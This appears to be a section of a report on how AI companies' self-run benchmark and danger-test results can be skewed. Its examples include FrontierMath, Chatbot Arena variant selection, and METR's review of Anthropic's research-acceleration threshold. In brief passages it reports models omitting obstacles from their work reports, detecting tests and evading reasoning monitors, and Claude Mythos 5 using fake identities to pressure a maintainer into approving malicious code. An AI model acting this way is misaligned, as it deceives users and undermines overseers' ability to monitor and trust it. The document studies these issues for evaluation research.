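When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as mathematics or programming problems. The company wants high scores because they help it win customers and recruit engineers. Like the inventors of new methods, it also runs many of the tests itself and decides how to run them.

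### Settings that change a score

The company decides how many attempts the model gets. A model with an even chance of solving each problem on any one try scores about 50 per cent with one attempt per problem. If it gets four independent attempts and a problem counts as solved when any of them succeeds, it scores about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴). Many reports therefore label a score "pass@1" when the model had a single attempt.

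Benchmark scores also depend on the computing budget, because many models do better when they can reason for longer. When OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it stated that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort", according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). A customer who pays for less reasoning may get worse results.

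The choice of harness can make a larger difference. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for one model and 15 per cent for another. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, its creators measured Astra at 63 per cent with their standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful one. OpenAI's announcement listed Astra's score as 99.99 per cent.

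Companies sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on two of its 2025 models because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477 but would have failed the other 23, its score on all 500 would have been 67 per cent. A company can also leave out a whole benchmark on which its model did badly, and the unpublished run leaves no public record, unlike a registered drug trial.

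Finally, the company chooses which scores to report for its rivals' models. It can run those models itself, perhaps with less care than its own, or copy someone else's scores from tests under different conditions. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included results from rerunning the competing models under a single setup. Türkoğlu used language models to extract this information and a script to check that the quotations they gave as support appeared in the reports.

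The Astra announcement shows how much a rival's score can affect a model's reported lead. OpenAI revised several figures within hours of publishing it. Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, stayed at 97.6 per cent, but the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83 per cent. Astra's lead therefore went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and setups, and that it made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the other revisions favoured Anthropic.

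### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies tested several variants of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

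Part of the winning variant's lead is luck, as it is when an inventor publishes the best of several variants of a method. Here the luck depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. If the variants are equally good and the luck follows a bell curve, each score has a 93.3 per cent chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true level. The chance that ten independent scores all fall below that point is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent, so half the time the top score will overstate the model's true level by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The average overstatement is also about 1.5 standard deviations. Each extra variant adds less, and with 27 variants the average is about 2.

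"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a small test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model were submitted to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a confidence interval of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much noise, publishing only the best score from ten identical copies would add about 15 points on average.

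Companies normally test variants that differ, so some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. For example, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and one may well have been better. But chance has usually helped the highest-scoring variant too, so its score still tends to be too high.

#### The operators' reply

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also objected that the team had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in a simulation where testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. This objection is sound, because a gain that large from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. Voting noise alone is much smaller than that, so most of the spread would have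 to come from real differences in quality.

Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That may still matter to companies, since Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, note that people publicly discuss leads of 5 to 20 points.

Arena also pointed out that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. If a model joins the leaderboard with 2,000 votes and a 12-point lead from luck, another 2,000 votes should cut that lead to about 6 points, but the launch publicity may be over by then. Arena planned to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models privately at once, so a company could test ten without getting the label.

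Arena said the two identical copies scored differently because of ordinary statistical noise, noting that their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but the criticism was that a company can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena's business depends on trust in its rankings and the critics had worked with Cohere, whose models compete in them.

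A company can also publish a score for a model that customers cannot use. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had done this with Llama 4, but Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve just over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had created. Earlier models had scored below 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and published its results on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. The model solved about 10 per cent of the problems.

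At least three innocent differences could explain the gap:

- **Computing budget.** OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the 25 per cent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's result, according to Dataconomy.
- **Model version.** An OpenAI employee told the public that the company had adjusted the released model for speed and cost, Candid.Technology reported.
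- **Question set.** Epoch AI used an updated version of FrontierMath.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, found some support for the second explanation. The released o3 also did significantly worse on the foundation's reasoning tests than the December preview had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Nobody has established how much each difference contributed.

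The score OpenAI reported need not have been false, but a customer who expected the released o3 to solve 25 per cent of the problems would have been disappointed, because it solved 10 per cent. That is still several times the score of earlier models, so the claim that o3 was well ahead of them held up better than the 25 per cent figure.

### Comparing reported and independent scores

One disputed score cannot show whether companies generally exaggerate their scores. Two projects have compared larger numbers of company-reported scores with independent ones, and they reached different conclusions.

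Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the reported scores.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
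| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, the difference for any one model had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be significant. Excluding Mistral Large, whose score came from an outside evaluator, six of the seven remaining differences favour the developer, and the average across all seven is 1.1 points in the developer's favour. That is compatible with no exaggeration or a small amount.

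The second comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue 2026), found a larger gap. It matched 194 pairs of scores, each pair for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

This comparison is the closest available counterpart to a sponsorship effect, but many of the tests may not have been comparable. SPAR's methods page, *How We Built This*, says that language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across databases, and that some pairs used different test setups. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data. An internal audit found 27 problems with the method, some of them serious. The same page calls one model's 0.2-point gap typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 points.

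The two results may differ because GPQA Diamond leaves testers relatively few choices. A model picks one of four answers to each question, whereas a programming benchmark also needs a harness, tools and a working computer environment. If companies gain mainly from such choices, the gap should be larger on complicated benchmarks, but neither project tested this. Even on GPQA Diamond, Anthropic reported 65 per cent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55 per cent over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings.

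Developers may also get higher scores because they know how to run their own models. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Independent testers can also get scores that are too low. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. In such cases, the developer's score may be closer to what the model can do, but customers may get results closer to the independent score.

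### Amazon's Ergo and its rivals

Companies sometimes publish results in which a competitor wins. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on AI SWE, a coding test that Amazon built from its own work, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent. Amazon also marked which scores came from its own runs and which came from independent leaderboards. The table shows all seven coding tests in the announcement.

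| Test | Who created it | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality | Amazon | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | Others | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Others | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Others | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | Others | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |

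Losing to Opus probably did Amazon little harm, because it was promoting Ergo as a fast, cheap model that customers can download, and Opus is not open-weight. The more important rival was Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's tests but lost to it on three of the four public coding tests and on all five of the other public tests in the announcement. Amazon emphasised that Ergo ranked first among *American* open-weight models on all seven coding tests, a comparison that excludes Kimi.

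Amazon argues that its own tests are more objective because it kept the test data out of training. The tests could also favour Ergo if Amazon developed the model with similar work in mind, or Kimi may have been better prepared for well-known public tests. The scores are consistent with any of these explanations.

Moonshot had also published unfavourable comparisons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own results, the earlier Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks. An independent index also ranked Fable 5 higher.

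### Evaluators with customers to please

An outside evaluator still has a conflict of interest if it depends on the companies whose models it ranks. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also publishes a leaderboard of their models. Its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it has ranked. Bansal and Maini point out that such a firm has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. It also has a reason to be fair, since a leaderboard is of little use if readers distrust it.

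Bias could arise even if the firm tries to be fair. If the same experts write training data for a client and later judge its model, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two firms' experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

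Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 61 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49 per cent of the time, so the choice of judge changed the result by about 12 percentage points. Human experts may judge differently, and Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and separate the staff who produce training data from those who run evaluations.

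Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems and had access to the solutions to all but a planned reserve of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work.

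OpenAI could therefore see many of the problems and answers before it announced o3's score. According to The Decoder, it had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it complied. Epoch AI can partly test for this by comparing a model's results on problems whose solutions its developer has seen with its results on equally hard problems from the reserve. If the model does much better on the first set, something is wrong. Epoch AI published the 10 per cent figure for o3 despite OpenAI's funding, and their agreement allowed the institute to publish results for any model.

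## Which result an AI company prefers from danger tests of its own model

An AI company wants a high score on almost any test of mathematics or programming. Its preference is harder to guess for a danger test, which measures whether a model can or would do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers often tie these tests to thresholds in their safety policies, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

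Readers can predict which result a drug company prefers, because it wants its drug to relieve symptoms without causing side effects. An AI company can benefit from either a low or a high result on a danger test. A low result may let it release a model sooner or avoid expensive security. A high result may impress customers, support the company's case for regulation, or justify offering the model only to selected organisations.

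A company can lower a danger score by adjusting the same settings that raise a benchmark score. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. It will get into about 5 per cent of networks with one attempt at each, and about 64 per cent with 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both figures are accurate, but only the second is useful to a bank facing an attacker who can keep trying.

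The table shows which results could serve a company's interests. It lists incentives and is not evidence of what any company has done.

| Type of test | Before release | At launch | When lobbying or raising money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Low: fewer safeguards, earlier release | High: advertises the model or justifies restricting it. Low: reassures ordinary customers | High: supports calls for regulation and suggests a technical lead. Low: supports the case against regulation |
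| Help with biological weapons | Low: less need for filters that also block harmless questions | Low: reassures customers and governments | High: supports calls for regulation. Low: supports the case against it |
| Speeding up AI research | Low: stays below a threshold that requires new precautions | High: suggests a very capable programmer | High: promises investors faster progress, or supports calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Low: calms fears of new restrictions |
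| Deceiving or disobeying users | Low: no need for retraining | Low: suggests a reliable product | High: supports calls for safety research. Low: suggests that the company can be trusted |

A company also has reasons to want accurate results, since a model more dangerous than its tests suggested could harm people and ruin the company's reputation. But the developer often sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it, whereas in drug approval a regulator makes the final decision.

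### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of further AI, out of concern that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the earlier rate.

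Under the second route, Anthropic may either observe the doubling or expect it. The company compares the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose an index of model ability used to rise by 15 points a year on average, and by 18 points a year in its fastest sustained period, and now rises by 29. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast as the average but only 1.6 times as fast as in the fastest period.

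Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research shortly before applying it. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the update among the changes since the previous report. The change is not outcome switching, because Anthropic declared it, but it makes the two reports harder to compare.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had concluded in May that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing made it weak evidence. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

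### The August report and METR's review

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor at less than 2. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

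METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public version's "less than 2" would also be true of 1.2, so its readers could not tell how close the company was to its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

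The two organisations still agreed on much of the substance, and their dispute was mainly over how to describe a borderline case. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators accept that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

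METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

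The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Method | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 |

Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look faster. METR also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the public data in *dprkay's Shortform* with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This fitted the data quite well, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from that one-time jump.

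METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less certain about AI's exact share.

METR had interests of its own. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which would be a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected rapid acceleration, so a prior belief in it seems less likely to have shaped the result.

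#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

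This reason is credible, because a rival could learn from such figures which research was producing results, and it would apply whether the figures were flattering or embarrassing. METR could still publish its main conclusion, which was less favourable to the August report than Anthropic's own account. The redactions therefore did not hide the disagreement, but they prevented outsiders from checking who was right. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside analyst might have chosen a different one.

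Anthropic does not redact every critical review. It could have vetoed or cut METR's October review of another part of the same report, on models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That review used only the company's internal report, while the November assessment used a much wider range of commercially sensitive data.

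### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it described the threshold differently in successive filings with the US financial regulator.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to recognise one in time before, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
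| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The company based the last statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had published a safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document was about a single model and the later statement was about where the company's research is heading.

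Anthropic's policy sensibly allows it to rely on expectations, since a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research that produced it has finished. A company that waits for the trend may take precautions too late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

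The order of events does not reveal a motive. The August report covered models up to mid-July, and the determination came almost four months later, when the company had newer models and more data. The company had also published figures for the acceleration before METR's report appeared. Mowshowitz cites a factor of at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Her view concerns November, so it does not contradict the researchers who doubted that the company had crossed the threshold by July.

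The share sale also gave Anthropic conflicting incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the first filing, argues that the company presented self-improving AI as its core business plan while playing down the danger. Rapid acceleration would help sell that plan. But US law makes companies liable for misleading investors about important risks, which gave Anthropic a reason to disclose a threshold that might lead to new restrictions. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the second filing, says the disclosure both supported Anthropic's claim to a technical lead and warned investors that safety constraints could slow its business.

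Anthropic states in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it has a formal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its mission of developing AI responsibly.

Meeting the threshold may also harm an AI company less than a failed trial harms a drug company, which would weaken the incentive to report a low result. Anthropic's plans for when a model meets the threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats, and testing models more systematically for hidden bad behaviour. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

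#### Eight times the code, twice the progress

A company can also choose among measures that give very different impressions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were each producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic released these figures while calling for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that cause. But it also warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and it thought the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

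These numbers are compatible with a factor below 2 in the August report, because researchers' productivity is only one source of progress. Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how the two are related. Models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at their usual rate. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast:

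0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power stays the same, effective labour must increase by the square of 3, or ninefold. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, depending on the assumptions, and she thinks sustaining the faster pace for months would take more, perhaps ten times.

The same calculation works in reverse. If researchers get four times as much done, algorithms improve √4 = 2 times as fast, and overall progress is 0.5 + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5 times as fast. A company in that position could truthfully report a fourfold gain to customers and a 1.5-fold gain in a safety report. The model is crude, but it shows why readers should check what a figure measures before comparing it with another.

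### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic drew attention to a high result when it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Critics called this hype. A warning that a product is too powerful for general sale also advertises its power, and a restricted launch can make the product seem more valuable. But a restriction also delays sales, and a general release of a capable hacking tool could do real damage.

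In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 characters but never checks how many a user types. Someone who notices the missing check has found a flaw. To exploit it, an attacker must write an input that overruns the space in exactly the way that makes the computer run the attacker's commands. If older models already notice most missing checks, a new model could be much better at exploiting flaws without finding many more of them.

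Epoch AI's review supports Anthropic's warning about attacks more strongly than its hopes for defence, because defenders must find a flaw and then fix it. The review also shows why "hype" and "danger" are not mutually exclusive, since the announcement could have been good publicity and still have described a real change.

Other outside evidence points to a jump but does not establish its size. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, a range in which METR has too few tasks to measure reliably. The security company Palo Alto Networks called the latest leading models "a step-change in capability". But it sells protection against hackers, so it too may benefit when people believe AI has made hackers more dangerous.

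Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The two-month gap could mean that the danger had been exaggerated, as critics might say, or that Anthropic had needed the time to build the safeguards, as the company might reply.

### Unfavourable results that companies published

Companies sometimes report findings that make their products look worse. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models did worse on two tests because they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

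This finding is awkward for a company that sells models for office work. An accountant might ask a model to add up twelve monthly spreadsheets, one of which is missing. If the model returns a total for eleven months without mentioning the gap, the accountant may not notice the error. OpenAI said that extra instructions in its coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced such omissions.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first result weakens one of OpenAI's favourable findings, that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, because a model that detects a simulation may behave better there than in a real office.

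OpenAI and Anthropic have also both disclosed failures during testing. OpenAI published a short report on a July incident in which a test of hacking ability led to a breach of its own research systems. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

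Anthropic made another embarrassing disclosure in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company had left its filters against biological-weapons questions off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

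That condition is hard to check. These disclosures show that companies publish some unflattering results, but not what share of them. A company with twenty bad findings could publish five and look candid. Antidepressant researchers could search the FDA's files for unpublished trials, but no comparable public files exist for danger tests. Publishing some bad results can also serve a company's interests, because it makes readers more likely to believe the good ones.

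### No single direction of bias

In 2026 Anthropic described one result more cautiously than its evaluators thought was warranted, publicised another that critics thought exaggerated, and declared a threshold met before it had observed a current model meet it. No single preference for high or low danger scores explains all three cases. They also do not show that Anthropic slanted any of the results, since each case can be explained without bias.

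A company may want either a low or a high score from a danger test, which makes a sponsorship effect harder to measure than it is for drugs. Suppose companies run 20 danger tests, and an independent laboratory repeats them under the same conditions. In ten tests, the companies wanted a low score and reported scores 10 points below the laboratory's. In the other ten, they wanted a high score and reported scores 10 points above. The average difference is zero, even though every company score differs from the laboratory's by 10 points. To find the bias, a researcher would have to sort the tests beforehand by which result the company had reason to want.

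If a company is about to release a model and a high danger score would delay it, the score is more likely to be too low than too high, perhaps because the testers gave the model too few attempts or poor tools. If the company is using the score to explain a restricted launch or argue for regulation, exaggeration is the greater concern. Bero and Grundy argued that a conflict of interest pushes judgement in a predictable direction. In a danger test, readers can predict that direction only if they know what the company will use the result for, and even then they may not be able to if the same result reaches regulators, customers and investors in the same week.

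## How far the medical findings apply to AI companies

Researchers could measure the sponsorship effect in drug trials because different parties, including rivals with opposite interests, had tested the same drugs and used similar outcomes. Researchers also knew which result each sponsor wanted, and they could find many of the trials that journals never published in registries and regulators' files. AI companies' tests of their own models meet few of these conditions.

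| Condition | Capability benchmarks | Danger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Different parties test the same product | Common after release | Rare, because outsiders mostly use their own tests |
| Rivals with opposite interests test it | Common, since companies publish scores for competitors | Rare |
| Testers agree on the outcome | Mostly, though settings differ | Seldom |
| A public register lists the tests begun | No | No |
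| Readers know which result the company wants | Yes, a high one | Only if they know how the company will use it |

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4, but it describes their work as open-ended testing using their own methods. If, for example, OpenAI's hacking test had 40 tasks and an outsider's had 25 different ones, a gap between the scores could come from the tasks, so it would be weak evidence of any difference between the testers.

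OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, much as Lilly and Janssen each paid for trials of the same two drugs. But each company designed its own scenarios, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that this involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

Antidepressant researchers could measure outcomes on the Hamilton scale, but AI regulators have not settled which outcomes to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are.

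Unpublished tests are even harder to study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. When companies give outsiders confidential information, they usually do so under individual contracts with undisclosed terms, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

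Oostrom's method of comparing trials of the same pair of drugs has almost no data to draw on in tests of how dangerous AI models are. The medical findings are a reason to suspect a sponsorship effect in those tests, but they don't show how large it would be, so nobody can use a percentage from antidepressant trials to correct a danger score.

### When skill and bias pull in opposite directions

In medicine, bias and expertise both raise the developer's result, which is why they are so hard to separate. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks is different. A skilled tester will get more out of the model, which raises the score, but a company that wants to release the model would prefer a low score. If the "gap" is the developer's score minus an outsider's on the same test, then, apart from chance:

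- in a drug or therapy trial, gap = skill + bias
- in a danger test before release, gap = skill − bias

Suppose an outsider gets a model to break into 50 of 100 test networks. The developer's extra skill would add 10, but bias from its wish to release the model subtracts 16, so it reports 44. Outsiders see only the gap of −6. If they can assume that the developer is at least as skilled as they are, they can infer a bias of at least 6. In a therapy trial, a gap of +6 could come from skill alone. However, if the developer's bias were only 7, it would report 53, and nobody would notice the bias.

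Often readers have only the company's own low score. A company's failure to make its model do harm is weaker evidence that the model is safe if the company wanted a low score, as the table shows. The table's percentages are invented, and it assumes that half of all models are dangerous and that each tester rates a model as high or low risk.

| Tester | Dangerous models rated low | Safe models rated low | Share of low-rated models that are dangerous |
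|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with no stake | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Less skilled outsider, with no stake | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Skilled developer, mild wish for a low score | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Skilled developer, strong wish for a low score | 40% | 90% | 31% |

When a developer wants to release its model, its low risk rating is weaker evidence than its skill in assessing the model would suggest. The rating is weaker evidence than an outsider's low rating only if the developer's bias outweighs its greater skill.

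The argument fails if the company wants a high score, perhaps to justify a restricted launch or support a call for regulation. Skill and bias then both raise the score, as they do in medicine, so a low score is more convincing.

It also fails when the finished product is tested with its safeguards on, because the developer's skill goes partly into building good filters, which lower the score. The same is true of tests for deception or disobedience if the developer has trained the model on similar situations. A low score could then mean that the product is safer, that the model has learned to pass the test, or that the tester was lenient.

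A company may also test its model with less skill than it has. Getting the best out of a model takes repeated work on prompts and tools, and a team that is pleased with a low first score can stop there. Outside testers may also stop early because they run out of time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. If the developer decides how long outsiders get, a low score from a rushed test does little to confirm the developer's own low score.

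The formula covers scores but not how a company describes them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that METR based its criticism of the August report's wording on Anthropic's own figures. Skill at running tests therefore cannot explain that disagreement.

### Models that grade their makers' models

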